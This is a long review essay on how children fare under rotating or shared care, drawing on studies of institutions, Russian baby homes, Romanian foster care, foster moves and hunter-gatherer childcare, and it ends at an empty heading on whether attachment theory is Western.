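Children from institutions often approach strangers, and seek comfort from them, as readily as they do people they know. Freud and Burlingham (1944), in *Infants Without Families*, saw this in their wartime London nursery, where some children ran up to strangers to show off their shoes. A two-year-old called Paul greeted friends and strangers alike with "hello" and an empty smile. Researchers call this indiscriminate friendliness, though some dislike the name. Roy cites Thomas O'Connor and colleagues, who found that such children were often clingy and shallow, seldom took part in a real exchange, and did not treat everyone exactly alike. O'Connor prefers to call the behaviour "disinhibited".

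Most studies measure indiscriminate friendliness by interviewing parents. Interviewers typically ask whether the child wanders off without checking where the parent is, how quickly the child approaches new adults, and whether the child would go home with someone they had just met. Parents may exaggerate, or take pride in a sociable child, so the Bucharest researchers also staged a test. A stranger rang the doorbell and asked the child to come along and see something. If the child went, a familiar researcher was waiting round the corner. Very few children who had never lived in an institution left with the stranger, but children who had lived in one did so far more often.

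Children often remain this friendly to strangers after they have a devoted family, which is evidence against Freud and Burlingham's view that only children without attachments behave this way. In a Canadian study of children adopted from Romania, Kim Chisholm (1998) found that securely attached children could be just as friendly to strangers as insecurely attached ones. Partly for this reason, American psychiatrists made "disinhibited social engagement disorder" a separate diagnosis from attachment disorder in 2013.

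A child could be attached to a parent and still not be wary of strangers if attachment and wariness are learned separately. In a family, a baby first learns to prefer one or two people and soon becomes wary of everyone else. On this account, a child who finds a parent at three can learn to prefer that parent without becoming wary of strangers. Tizard's children complicate the account, because they were afraid of strangers at two and lost that fear while still in the nursery.

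Chisholm suggested that friendliness becomes a habit because it gets children attention. In a nursery, a child who charms every passing adult gets more of it than one who waits for a favourite nurse to come back on duty. After adoption, most adults are kind to a friendly four-year-old, so the child has little reason to drop the habit. Others think that these children have trouble controlling their impulses in general, which would explain why so many are also inattentive. Both explanations could be true, and the evidence doesn't clearly favour either.

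Having a preferred caregiver in the institution seems to help. The *Lancet* Commission cites studies in which children who had one were less indiscriminately friendly, including a Portuguese study that accounted for prenatal and family risks. But staff may have bonded more with the children who were easiest to love, which could also explain the finding.

How long the behaviour lasts varies. In Tizard's group, children who were friendly to strangers at eight were no more likely than the others to be so at 16, but according to their parents they tended to be less discriminating in choosing friends. Romanian adoptees who had spent a long time in far harsher institutions still had raised rates of disinhibited behaviour some 20 years after adoption.

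### Practice babies

American universities once ran something close to an experiment in rotating care. From 1919, home economics students at Cornell University learned infant care by looking after a baby borrowed from a child welfare agency. Other colleges did the same until after the Second World War. The baby lived with a group of students in a "practice house" or apartment, where they took turns acting as its mother under supervision. Cornell named its first baby Dicky Domecon, short for "domestic economy". After a year or so, the babies usually went to adoptive families.

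These babies had many caregivers in quick succession, but they also had excellent food and a great deal of attention. That combination would be useful to study, but almost nothing is known about how they turned out. Nobody appears to have followed a group of them into later childhood or adult life, and a few individual stories are not enough to generalize from. Families were keen to adopt them, but that is weak evidence about their development.

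### Orphans in five poorer countries

Dozier (2012), in *Institutional Care for Young Children*, argues that institutional care is at odds with what young children need, and many governments and aid agencies want to close orphanages altogether. The main evidence on the other side is *A Comparison of the Wellbeing of Orphans and Abandoned Children Ages 6–12* (Whetten, Ostermann and colleagues, 2009), which compared 1,357 children in 83 institutions with 1,480 living in families in the same areas of Cambodia, Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Tanzania. All the children had lost one or both parents or been abandoned. Those in institutions were no worse off in health, growth, emotional difficulties or cognitive tests, and they generally did better than children living with relatives or others who were not their parents. Once the researchers allowed for place, age and sex, the type of care explained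 0.3 to 7 per cent of the differences between children, depending on the measure.

The results were much the same three years later. Whetten, Ostermann and colleagues (2014), in *Three-Year Change in the Wellbeing of Orphaned and Separated Children*, found that the children in institutions were slightly taller for their age and, according to their caregivers, healthier, while those in families had slightly fewer emotional difficulties. More of the institution children had dropped out of the study (27 per cent, against 13 per cent), but the dropouts had similar starting scores to the children who stayed.

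This was a large, carefully sampled study, and it is strong evidence against the claim that every institution harms every child. It is much weaker evidence about infants in the care of shift staff. Only 5 per cent of the institution children had entered their current home before the age of two, and three-quarters had entered at age five or later. Most had probably spent their early years in a family and formed attachments there. The researchers also defined an institution broadly, as a home with at least five orphans from two or more families. Some of these homes were large and ran on shifts, but others were small, with live-in caregivers who stayed for years.

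The choice of comparison group matters just as much. At the start of the study, the institution children were on average one standard deviation shorter than the World Health Organization's standard for their age, but orphans living with families nearby were just as short. Poverty, illness or the loss of a parent may have slowed growth in both groups. Many studies in the *Lancet* review compared children with norms of this kind, and by that method the institutions would seem to have stunted these children badly. Other local orphans are the right comparison for a government deciding whether to close an orphanage, because the children would probably go to similar homes. But comparing against them is a poor way to find out what a child loses by growing up without a continuous caregiver, since some of them may have lost theirs too.

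The study did not test attachment or friendliness to strangers, the areas in which Tizard's well-fed, well-taught children differed most from others. Its measure of emotional difficulties relied largely on caregivers' reports, and 193 caregivers answered for all 1,357 children in institutions, about seven each. A caregiver responsible for that many reports may not notice that a quiet child is unhappy.

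*Factors affecting the psychosocial well-being of orphan and separated children*, a later analysis of 2,013 of the children, found that those who received better care had better psychosocial well-being. When the quality of care was the same, it made almost no difference whether they lived in an institution or with a family.

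## Is the harm done by changing caregivers or by poor care?

If the quality of care matters more than where a child lives, an orphanage might need kinder staff more than different shifts. A Russian and American team tested this in St. Petersburg by training the staff at one institution without changing their shifts. They also trained the staff at a second institution, but changed the shifts there as well. The project's main report appeared in 2008.

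### Three baby homes

Russian baby homes are state institutions for children from birth to the age of four. Those in St. Petersburg suited the question because they already had adequate food, medicine and toys, and enough staff, as *The Effects of Improving Caregiving on Early Development* explains. But caregivers did their work briskly, with little talk or play, and a child met 60 to 100 of them in two years. According to Groark, Groza and colleagues (2012), in *The Development and Care of Institutionally Reared Children*, children in two such homes never saw the same caregiver two days in a row.

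The team left one home unchanged. In a second, the training home, it taught caregivers to respond warmly, follow the children's lead in play and adapt to each child, but kept the old shifts. In the third, the restructured home, caregivers took the same course and the team also reorganised their work. Groups shrank from 10–14 children to 5–7. Each group got two primary caregivers with staggered shifts, so one was there for nearly all the children's waking hours, seven days a week. Four secondary caregivers helped, and each group had its own regular substitutes. The number of caregivers a child saw in a week fell from about nine to six. Children no longer moved to new wards as they grew. For an hour every morning and every afternoon, visitors and specialists had to stay away while caregivers played with their group.

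Even in the restructured home, a child who stayed 19 months or more met about 30 caregivers, far more than in a family. Staff left their jobs at the same rate in all three homes. The reform improved consistency, but it reduced turnover mainly by ending the ward transfers, so the study can't show what happens when staff stay in their jobs longer.

### What the infants gained

Hawk, McCall and colleagues (2018), in *Caregiver Sensitivity and Consistency and Children's Prior Family Experience*, analysed the records of 285 children: 95 in the unchanged home, 104 in the training home and 86 in the restructured home. Examiners had tested each child two or three times during roughly its first year there. A child's score was the age at which a typical child can do what this child does, divided by the child's real age and multiplied by 100. A four-month-old who behaves like a three-month-old scores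 75. If the same child behaves like an eight-month-old at 12 months, it scores 67. A falling score therefore means slow progress rather than lost skills.

The main comparison covers the 195 children who had never lived with a family and entered a home by the age of three months. The table shows how many points their scores rose or fell each month.

| Scale | Unchanged home | Training home | Restructured home |
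|---|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional skills | −2.2 | +1.1 | +3.1 |
| Communication | −2.7 | −0.2 | +1.8 |
| Cognition, relative to the unchanged home | 0 | +3.2 | +1.9 |

In the unchanged home, infants fell further behind in social skills and communication. In the training home they roughly kept pace with other children, and in the restructured home they caught up. Infants in both reformed homes progressed faster in cognition than those in the unchanged home, but the new shifts brought no further gain. Hawk and colleagues conclude that sensitivity matters more for cognitive development and consistency more for social and emotional development.

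This is plausible. A baby can learn that a dropped spoon falls no matter who keeps handing it back, but it has to deal with the same person many times to learn whether to run to her or how she shows that she is cross.

The numbers support the contrast fairly well. Social scores rose 2.0 points a month faster in the restructured home than in the training home, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.8. Cognitive scores rose 1.3 points a month more slowly, with an interval from 3.2 points slower to 0.5 points faster. The new shifts probably helped cognition little, if at all. But these intervals account only for chance differences between children, not for differences between the homes.

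### Why the result is less clear than it looks

Each condition had only one home, and the project's 2008 report, *The Effects of Early Social-Emotional and Relationship Experience*, describes the assignment as non-random. If the restructured home happened to have an exceptional director, her influence would look the same as an effect of the new shifts. Testing more children in the same three homes would not solve this problem.

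The study also did not include a fourth home that had the new shifts but no training. It can therefore show what consistency adds when staff have learned to be sensitive, but not whether infants benefit from seeing the same cold, hurried caregiver every day.

Sensitivity also differed between the two reformed homes. Caregivers in both learned the course material, according to tests before and after. But within a year, observers rated staff in the restructured home higher on how they behaved with children than staff in the other two homes. Staff in the training home improved only modestly, and they scored higher than staff in the unchanged home in the second year partly because ratings in the unchanged home fell. Caregivers may find it easier to apply the training with six children they know than with a dozen they hardly know. Infants in the restructured home had caregivers who were both more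 familiar and more sensitive, and either difference could explain their social progress.

Hawk and colleagues' reading has one good defence against this objection. If extra sensitivity were the whole explanation, infants in the restructured home should also have gained more in cognition than those in the training home, and they didn't. But infants in the training home started with cognitive scores about eight points lower. Children who score unusually low on a first test tend to do better on the next one even if nothing has changed, which may have inflated the training home's gains. In social skills, the two reformed homes started level, but both were about 15 points below the unchanged home. The benefit of consistency is therefore easier to trust than the overall benefit of the reforms.

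Differences between individual caregivers don't fully fit the theory either. The team filmed each child playing for five minutes with the caregiver who knew it best. When caregivers behaved more positively than at other assessments, the child's social and communication scores were no higher, and its cognitive score tended to be lower. Cognitive scores did tend to be higher when caregiver and child were more engaged with each other. These results don't refute the theory, because five minutes is a small sample of a child's care and the caregiver on film could be a different person each time. But they do mean that the theory's support comes almost entirely from comparing three buildings.

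The benefit of training alone also depends on which children researchers include. The 2008 evaluation found few differences between the training home and the unchanged home, but it mixed infants who had lived with a family with infants who never had, which hid much of the effect. Hawk and colleagues found clear differences after they separated the two groups. In the training home, children who had lived with a family gained about three points a month less in cognition than those who hadn't. In the unchanged home, only the children who had never lived with a family declined in social skills and communication.

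Hawk and colleagues see further support for their theory in the children who had spent at least nine months with a family. In the restructured home, these children started with much better social scores than the others but no better cognitive scores. The researchers suggest that their parents had been consistent but not necessarily sensitive. But children in the other two homes who had spent as long with a family had no such advantage. The first test usually came a month or two after arrival, so the restructured home may have preserved social skills that children lost in the other two. The difference may also be due to chance, since there were only 49 such children across the three homes.

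### Interaction, transfers and group size

The new shifts came with smaller groups, and a caregiver with six children has more time for each than one with twelve. Warner and colleagues (2017), in *Caregiver-child interaction, caregiver transitions, and group size as mediators*, tried to separate these influences in 163 children aged 11 to 19 months. They used mediation analysis, which tests whether the effect of a reform shrinks or disappears once researchers account for something the reform changed.

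Children in the restructured home showed better attachment behaviour than those in the unchanged home. The quality of caregiver-child interaction and the frequency of caregiver changes accounted for this difference, but group size did not. None of the three explained why children in the restructured home also grew better. Warner and colleagues conclude that the quality of interaction matters most, and that lasting relationships may help less directly, by supporting good interaction.

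This makes group size a less likely explanation for attachment, though the analysis didn't cover the social skills in Hawk and colleagues' study. The analysis can't fully separate the other two influences, because children with few changes of caregiver were nearly always in the restructured home, where the staff had also taken the course. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because an attached child is probably easier to play with.

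Another analysis from the project looked at children's moves to new wards. According to *Interventions to promote child development in institutionalized children* (Martins, Porto and colleagues, 2025), it found that changes of room, group and caregiver can harm children, but less so when caregivers interact with them sensitively. If so, good care partly protects children from the effects of turnover, and an orphanage that can't keep its staff still has good reason to train them.

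The project team's review, *Early Caregiver-Child Interaction and Children's Development*, attributes the gains, which came without any change in food or medical care, to better interaction between caregivers and children. On this view, frequent changes of caregiver do harm largely because new caregivers haven't had time to get to know the baby and so give worse care.

A two-week training course for caregivers has had some success without changing their shifts. In a trial that randomly assigned whole institutions, caregivers who took the course still reported less maltreatment and less approval of violent discipline a year later, according to *Sustainability of effects and secondary long-term outcomes*. Random assignment makes this design stronger than that of the St. Petersburg study, but the caregivers were reporting on their own behaviour after being taught how they should behave.

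### Did the benefits last?

The differences between the three St. Petersburg homes, both in how staff behaved and in how children scored when leaving the homes, lasted at least six years after the project ended. *Maintaining a Social‐Emotional Intervention and Its Benefits for Institutionalized Children* bases this on observations of care for 298 children and test scores for 357. The differences lasted too long to be explained by a brief burst of staff enthusiasm, though a good director who stayed for years could explain them.

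Once children had moved to families, the differences mostly faded. *The development of children placed into different types of Russian families* followed 135 children who had spent an average of 14 months in one of the homes and then nearly three years with relatives or other families. The children had left the homes at very different levels of development, but their new parents' ratings differed less than the researchers expected. But children from the restructured home were less indiscriminately friendly to strangers, less aggressive and defiant, and had fewer similar behaviour problems.

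Parents rated many things, so some of the differences may be due to chance. But indiscriminate friendliness is the trait we would most expect to depend on consistent caregivers, since Tizard's well-taught nursery children had it too. Encouragingly, a good family could make up for much of what the worst of the three homes had failed to provide.

### Fewer caregivers in Bucharest and Kazakhstan

In Bucharest, researchers compared a standard ward with a pilot unit in the same institution, so a difference between directors could not explain the result. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) reports that the pilot unit reduced the number of caregivers each child saw in a week from 17 to 4. Anna Smyke and colleagues reported in 2002 that toddlers in the pilot unit showed fewer signs of attachment disorder than those on the standard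 ward.

The pilot unit may be the clearest test of having fewer, more familiar caregivers. But the children weren't randomly assigned to it, and the signs of disorder came from interviews with caregivers. A caregiver who shares a child with 16 colleagues may say the child has no favorite because she has never been there when the child showed a preference. Caregivers on the pilot unit may also have become more sensitive as they got to know the children, as those in St. Petersburg seem to have.

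The larger Bucharest study is the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to an institution. It began in 2001 with 136 children who had been abandoned at or soon after birth. Researchers recruited and supported foster families, and drew names from a hat to decide which half of the children would go to them. Those children were almost two years old on average when they moved.

At 42 months, 49 per cent of the foster group were securely attached to their caregiver, compared with 18 per cent of the usual-care group and 65 per cent of local children who had always lived with their own families. The difference between the two randomised groups was 31 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 15 to 47). Because the children were assigned to these groups at random, the improvement was very likely due to foster care and not to earlier differences between the children.

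But moving to a foster family changed almost everything at once. The child had one or two caregivers instead of many, saw them every day, and shared their attention with far fewer children. The foster parents had also promised to commit to the child. So the trial is excellent evidence that institutional care harms attachment, but it does little to identify which part of that care is responsible.

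Before the trial began, Zeanah and colleagues found that children in the institutions who received better care had more fully formed and better organised attachments, even after accounting for the children's cognitive level. However, the review *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care* reports that by 42 months, the quality of care was no longer related to security among the children assigned to usual care. It notes that the researchers had observed quality only once and that some children had since changed caregivers. Good care from one caregiver may do little for a child's attachment to the next.

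In Kazakhstan, local staff made similar changes after some outside training. *Case report* (McCall, Groark and colleagues, 2022) describes four reorganised wards in two institutions. Previously, 9 to 12 caregivers had looked after about 12 children, usually with different people on duty every day. The new wards had six or seven children of mixed ages and four daytime caregivers. At least one of the two main caregivers was there every day.

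The researchers measured only height and weight, but these can reflect the quality of care, since children can grow poorly in a cold, neglectful institution even when they have enough to eat. Before the reforms, 165 children averaged about one standard deviation below international norms, with little change as they got older. Eleven infants and toddlers spent at least four months in the fully reformed wards before the age of two. Of the six who arrived in their first year, four gained between 1.5 and 2 standard deviations in height. Of the five who arrived later, two made clear gains.

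Two of those first six had begun to catch up before the new wards were ready, as very small children in these institutions often did. The staff also chose which children to admit, and nobody measured how caregivers behaved with them. The growth is impressive, but we can't tell whether consistency, sensitivity or smaller groups caused it.

### When a parent stays the same

Most children who lose a caregiver lose a nursery worker and still go home to the same parents in the evening. Day care is therefore a useful comparison, because caregivers can change often without the child losing every familiar adult. Some nurseries practise "continuity of care", keeping the same caregiver with the same group of children for several years instead of moving the children to a new room at each birthday.

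Hawk and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Diane Horm and others that linked less continuity to poorer self-control, initiative and attachment among infants and toddlers. Karen Ruprecht and colleagues (2016) found that caregivers in continuity rooms were more involved with toddlers and reported fewer problem behaviours. These results agree with those from St. Petersburg, but nurseries that keep their staff may also pay better and attract easier-going families. Where caregivers supply the ratings, they may also judge children they have known for years more kindly than children they met recently.

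*Randomized Video-Feedback Intervention in Home-Based Childcare*, a randomised trial, comes closer to showing why time together matters. Researchers helped some caregivers become more sensitive by reviewing films of their interactions with the children. The children's wellbeing did not improve on average, but it improved more among those who had been with their caregiver for longer, after accounting for age. Their time with the caregiver ranged from 3 to 36 months. This suggests that a child needs to know a caregiver before it can benefit fully from her new skill. But researchers often find such patterns by chance when they look at subgroups after finding no average effect, so the result needs repeating.

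No one has shown that ordinary nursery turnover produces anything like the attachment problems found in orphanages. A parent who remains available probably protects the child from much of the effect of losing a nursery caregiver.

### One family after another

Unlike children in a baby home, foster children usually see the same people every day, but they lose them all at each move, often along with their school and friends.

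Children who move more often have more behaviour problems, but foster parents are also more likely to give up on a child who hits people or runs away. Rae Newton and colleagues (2000) followed 415 young people in foster care and found that aggressive and disruptive behaviour at the start was the best predictor of later moves. But moves also predicted worse behaviour later, even among children who had no unusual problems to begin with.

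David Rubin and colleagues (2007) tried to allow for this by studying 729 American foster children over 18 months and comparing those who had looked equally likely to move. Among the children at lowest risk of instability, 22 per cent of those who soon settled in a lasting placement had behaviour problems at the end, compared with 36 per cent of those who never settled. Such comparisons account only for what researchers have measured, and a foster mother may know within days that a placement won't work, for reasons that aren't in any file.

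In the Bucharest trial, 37 of the 65 children in the foster group had left their original foster family by the age of 16 to 18. Those who had stayed were doing better, with fewer psychiatric symptoms, although the two groups had been similar as toddlers. Nobody randomised the moves, so this comparison is no stronger as evidence than other foster care research. Still, three studies now show the same pattern, so moving itself probably does some of the harm.

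### Unpredictable care

Changing caregivers might harm a baby even if the new one were just as kind, because babies may learn from regular patterns in what adults do, and constant changes would break up those patterns. Elysia Davis, Tallie Baram and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2017. They filmed 128 mothers playing with their infants and recorded each time a mother spoke, touched the baby or showed it something. Then they calculated how predictable each signal was from the one before.

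Their measure is the entropy rate, H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂ pᵢⱼ. Here πᵢ is how often the mother is in state i (talking while holding up a toy, for example), and pᵢⱼ is the probability that state j comes next. If a mother always strokes her baby after speaking to it, that step adds nothing to the total. If she is equally likely to do any of four things next, that step has two bits of uncertainty.

Infants whose mothers were less predictable had lower cognitive scores at age two and poorer memory at six and a half. In a companion experiment, giving rat mothers too little nesting material made their care fragmented, and their young later had poorer spatial memory. A 2019 study of families in California and Finland linked mothers' unpredictability to weaker effortful control (the ability to hold back an impulse) in their children.

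The same mathematics suggests that changes of caregiver would matter when a baby can't tell its caregivers apart. Suppose one nurse always picks up a crying baby before speaking to it, and another always speaks first. Each nurse is perfectly predictable, but a baby that can't tell them apart faces one bit of uncertainty every time it cries, because the two responses are equally likely. Once it can tell them apart, the uncertainty disappears as soon as it sees which nurse has come. A baby could therefore find six familiar caregivers quite predictable, but not fifty it barely knows.

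Extending this from one mother to a rota of caregivers is an inference, because Davis and colleagues measured moment-to-moment changes in one person's behaviour, not day-to-day changes of caregiver. Their human evidence is also correlational, and mothers may pass on genes that affect attention or impulsiveness. The idea doesn't fit the St. Petersburg results perfectly either. Unpredictable signals were associated with poorer cognition and memory, but children in the restructured home made no extra cognitive gains from having more consistent caregivers. The link with self-control fits better, since children from that home were later less aggressive.

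### What can be said about each feature

Martins and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of attempts to improve institutional care and found that children benefited, but the programmes differed too much to show which parts mattered most. Still, some features of care have better evidence than others.

*Sensitivity* has the strongest evidence of an independent effect. Infants in the training home developed faster cognitively than those in the unchanged home, although they had just as many caregivers. Tizard's study of nursery children supports this, but also suggests that attachment requires more than a series of kind adults.

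*Consistency* probably matters most for attachment and social skills. The restructured home and the Bucharest pilot unit both support this, as does the evidence from kibbutz infants whose parents were responsive by day and absent at night. But in the two institutions, familiarity may have helped partly by making caregivers more sensitive. Someone planning a rota can aim for consistency and sensitivity together, but we don't know how much a familiar caregiver helps a child without responding warmly.

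Changing caregivers probably also does harm, judging by foster children who lose their whole family at each move. The harm seems smaller when a parent remains. Nearly all the evidence is observational.

Researchers hardly measured *coordination* between caregivers. The two primary caregivers in each St. Petersburg group may have learned to handle a child in similar ways, or told each other how the child had slept, and this could have contributed to the results.

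The evidence of harm is weakest for the *number of caregivers*. Every reform that reduced the number also gave children more time with each remaining caregiver. Infants in the restructured home still had six caregivers a week, and their social skills improved faster than those of other children their age.

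## How do children fare where many people share care from birth?

A baby among the Efe, foragers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, usually has more caregivers than the six a week in the restructured St. Petersburg home. In the 1980s researchers counted an average of 14 people caring for each infant, with a range of 5 to 24. But these caregivers lived in the same small camp as the baby and its mother. Forager camps therefore come closer than any institution to showing how having many caregivers affects a child when those caregivers don't keep changing.

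An *alloparent* is anyone other than a parent who helps care for the young. Most field studies instead separate mothers from all other caregivers, so their figures for helpers include fathers.

### Who holds the baby?

Researchers usually follow one child at a time and note at short intervals who is holding it, feeding it or answering its cries. *Hunter-Gatherer Infancy and Childhood in the Context of Human Evolution* (Konner, 2016) brings together such studies of nine peoples, five of which are shown in the table. The measures and the children's ages differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the groups.

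| People | What researchers recorded | Mother | Helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efe, DR Congo | Physical contact | 61% at 3 weeks, 40% at 18 weeks | 39%, then 60% |
| Aka, Central African Republic | Holding in forest camps | 51% in the first four months, 87.5% at 8 to 12 months | 49%, then 12.5% |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Holding of infants and toddlers | 69% | 31%, including fathers 7% and maternal grandmothers 4% |
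| Agta, Philippines | Who was looking after the child, up to age eight | Just over 50% | Elder sisters 10%, grandmothers 7.5%, fathers 4% |
| !Kung, Botswana | Physical contact | 75–80% | 20–25% |

The mother's share of care depends on the child's age and on where everyone is, so a single figure for each group would be misleading. People in an Aka camp pass a baby of one to four months around about seven times an hour, but outside the camp its mother holds it nearly 90 per cent of the time. According to the review *Lonely, stressed-out moms*, helpers hold Hadza babies 85 per cent of the time in the first days after birth. Efe mothers account for about half of a baby's social contact in the first six months and 63 per cent at eight months, around the age when babies begin to seek out particular people. Babies' own behaviour may explain some of that rise, since fussier Efe infants spent more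 time with their mothers and had fewer helpers.

Anthropologists have often cited the !Kung as an example of intensive mothering. In *Who Responds to Crying?*, Kruger and Konner (2010) went back to records Konner had made between 1969 and 1975, when the !Kung still lived mainly by foraging. He had watched each infant for six 15-minute sessions, noting what happened in every five-second block. In 58.5 hours of observation, 29 infants cried 177 times. The mother alone answered 46 per cent of these bouts, other people alone 28 per cent, and the mother and others together 14 per cent. Nobody answered the remaining 12 per cent, which lasted less than nine seconds on average. A mother was alone with her baby in only two of the 234 sessions.

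Mothers responded to every bout of crying that lasted 30 seconds or more. This is weak evidence that only a mother can settle a very upset baby, because there were only about ten such bouts and a longer cry gives a mother more time to arrive. The figures may also understate what helpers do when the mother is away, because Konner started a session only if she was within ten feet of the baby.

### A day with a BaYaka child

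The most detailed recent study is of the Mbendjele BaYaka, who forage in the rainforest of the Republic of Congo. *Sensitive responsiveness and multiple caregiving networks among Mbendjele BaYaka hunter-gatherers* (2023), by the anthropologists Nikhil Chaudhary and Gul Deniz Salali and the psychiatrist Annie Swanepoel, analyses observations of 18 children under four. The observer watched each child for 12 hours of daylight and recorded every 30 seconds who was with the child.

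According to Simply Psychology's summary of the results, somebody responded to 99 per cent of crying bouts, usually within 25 seconds. People comforted or fed the child and never scolded it. Infants under 18 months were in physical contact with someone for 9.2 of the 12 hours and alone for less than 15 minutes. Children from 18 months to four years had 7 hours of contact and about 36 minutes alone. Helpers gave 40 to 50 per cent of the care, and fathers only a small part of that.

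In SAPIENS's *To Raise Children, We Must First Raise Parents*, Salali describes the people who help BaYaka mothers care for their babies. Most of these helpers were children, who together provided more care than fathers or grandmothers. Helpers handled over 40 per cent of crying bouts without the mother. They soothed a crying baby by drumming on its back or yodelling gently. Salali, who had never held a newborn before her own son, writes that any BaYaka child had more practice at parenting than she did.

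Accounts of the study give different numbers of caregivers, partly because they count different things. About 14 people came within arm's reach of a child during the day, but only seven or eight besides the mother held the child or gave close care. The help was very unequally divided among them. One helper typically gave more than half of it, a second gave about a quarter, and the top four together gave over 90 per cent.

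Suppose a baby has nine caregivers and 9.2 hours of contact a day, with helpers providing 45 per cent of it. The mother then holds or touches the baby for about five hours, the main helper for two and the second helper for one. Two more share roughly 40 minutes, which leaves about 25 minutes for everybody else. One way to summarise such a day is the effective number of caregivers, N = 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is each person's share of the contact. If all nine had equal shares, N would be 9. For this baby, N = 1/(0.55² + 0.225² + 0.11² + …), or about 2.7, which is close to the value for a child with three caregivers who share contact equally.

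Each child also had, on average, one helper who looked after no other small child. *Hunter-gatherer approach to childcare suggests that the key to mother and child* (2023), a University of Cambridge statement about the study, reports more than five caregivers per child in these camps. In English nurseries, one adult may look after five two-year-olds.

But twelve hours is a short time. A cousin who carries the baby all day on Monday may be away fishing on Tuesday, so care might be spread more evenly over a month. The observer also did not observe the nights, which seem to have mattered so much in the kibbutz.

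### Near the child, and caring for it

In *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks*, Chaudhary, Page and colleagues (2024) had everyone in six Agta and three BaYaka camps wear small radio sensors for five to nine days. Every two minutes, the sensors recorded who was within three metres of each of 49 children under four. Mothers accounted for only 21 to 22 per cent of the contacts.

This is consistent with the finding that BaYaka mothers give half or more of the hands-on care, because the sensors record who was close enough to help, whether or not they did. If a mother and four other people sit beside a child all day, she accounts for only a fifth of the child's contacts.

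Among the helpers, brothers and sisters accounted for about 30 per cent of the time near the child, and unrelated people for another 30 per cent. The average unrelated person in the camp accounted for less than 2 per cent, but the three who spent the most time near a child together accounted for about 20 per cent. A child may therefore know somebody outside its family very well. Mesman, Minter and colleagues (2017), in *Universality Without Uniformity*, point out that several caregivers are present at once in a forager camp, whereas in Western families they usually take turns. Caregivers in the camp can therefore watch how the others handle the baby, which should help with coordination, though the researchers didn't measure this.

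The Agta and BaYaka studies didn't measure caregiver turnover either. The Agta and the BaYaka often move between camps, and a week of observation can't show whether the neighbour who carries a baby today will still live nearby next year. Mothers and young siblings usually move with the child, so the child probably keeps its main caregivers. But the claim that forager children rarely lose a caregiver is based more on what anthropologists know of camp life than on any count.

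*Reframing Mother–Child Closeness and Cooperative Caregiving* (Tanaka, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether children who get more help from others get less care from their mothers. It used the same method to compare the !Xun of Namibia, known for close mothering, with the Baka of Cameroon, known for shared care, drawing on over 500 hours of observations of 40 children. Among children under 30 months, !Xun mothers were holding the child in 27 per cent of half-minute intervals and Baka mothers in 28 per cent. Helpers were holding the child in 15 per cent of intervals among the !Xun and 24 per cent among the Baka. The Baka children's extra help seems to have been in addition to their mothers' care.

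This is a modest test, because it compares only one village from each people, using records made 19 years apart. It does suggest that earlier researchers' different methods exaggerated the contrast. Kruger and Konner also suggest that !Kung mothers can be so responsive because they have company and help. That is plausible, but they didn't compare mothers who had more help with mothers who had less.

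### What happens to the children

Researchers know much more about who cares for forager children than about how the children turn out. The best-studied outcome is survival, and most of that research is on farmers. In 2008 Rebecca Sear and Ruth Mace reviewed 45 studies of societies with little or no modern contraception or medicine. In every society with suitable data, at least one relative besides the mother was linked to better child survival. This was often the maternal grandmother, but it was the father in only about a third of the studies. A family whose grandmother is still alive may also be healthier or better fed, so these links don't prove that her care helped the child survive.

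Among the !Kung, help with feeding children may have mattered as much as help with holding them. Konner cites Nancy Howell's finding that parents with two or more children could not feed them without help from others. Even with shared care, about one in five Aka babies died in their first year.

The best evidence on attachment also comes from the Aka. Courtney Meehan and Sean Hawks recorded whom infants followed, reached for or otherwise sought out. On average, infants sought out five or six people, including their mothers. Mothers received almost 75 per cent of this behaviour at 6 to 11 months and over 60 per cent later, which leaves roughly 5 to 8 per cent for each of the others. Konner concludes that no helper rivals the mother. That is clearly right in terms of time, but how often a child seeks someone out is an imperfect guide to how much that person matters. A toddler may turn to its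 grandmother only twice a day and still need her badly when its mother is ill.

Aka infants seldom fussed when their mothers left them with a helper, and they fussed less when the helper was more sensitive. Most of these separations lasted under ten minutes, so they are weak evidence of how an infant would cope with a long one.

Strange Situation results are rare outside cities and rich countries. Mary True and colleagues tested some 40 infants among the Dogon, who farm in Mali and live in extended families. They reported in 2001 that 67 per cent were secure with their mothers, which is at least as high as the usual share. The sample is so small that the margin of error is about 14 points either way, but there is no sign that growing up among many relatives had weakened the tie to the mother.

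Having many caregivers does not necessarily make a child friendly with everyone. !Kung infants and toddlers protested strongly at strangers, unlike many of the nursery children Tizard studied in London. Konner cautions that there is too little information on other foragers to generalise.

The evidence on sharing is even thinner. In an experimental game described by Chaudhary and colleagues, older Agta children willingly shared food with younger ones. Barry Hewlett, Michael Lamb and others have proposed that responsive care teaches forager infants to trust people, and that this trust later makes sharing easier. But Agta children also grow up watching adults share food every day, which could by itself explain their generosity.

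Nobody seems to have followed forager infants into adulthood the way researchers followed children from kibbutzim and institutions. ACAMH's *Hunter-gatherer childhoods may offer clues to improving education and wellbeing* (2023) reports that Chaudhary and Swanepoel called for research on forager children's mental health. Their BaYaka study recorded the care children received but not its psychological effects.

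### When adults discourage a favourite

Farmers share care too, but often with different aims. Among the Nso of Cameroon, adults value a calm, undemanding child and discourage a baby from becoming attached only to its mother, who needs to be able to leave it with others while she works. The psychologist Hiltrud Otto described Nso mothers as "generally neither sensitive nor mind-minded", meaning that they seldom treated the baby as someone with thoughts and wishes of its own.

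Otto also watched how Nso one-year-olds responded to an unfamiliar woman. Many let her pick them up without protest or much expression. They only tolerated the stranger, whereas children from institutions, whose indiscriminate friendliness might look similar, often ran up to strangers. A blank face may mean that a child is at ease or has learned not to show fear. Adults who want a calm baby would welcome either, and neither shows that the child lacks attachments.

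Responsiveness doesn't simply rise with the number of caregivers. Kruger and Konner cite a comparison of the Aka with their farming neighbours, the Ngandu. At three to four months, Aka infants spent less than half as much time crying or fussing as Ngandu infants, and Ngandu caregivers were three times as likely to leave a cry or fuss unanswered. Euro-American families fell in between.

### Is attachment theory Western?

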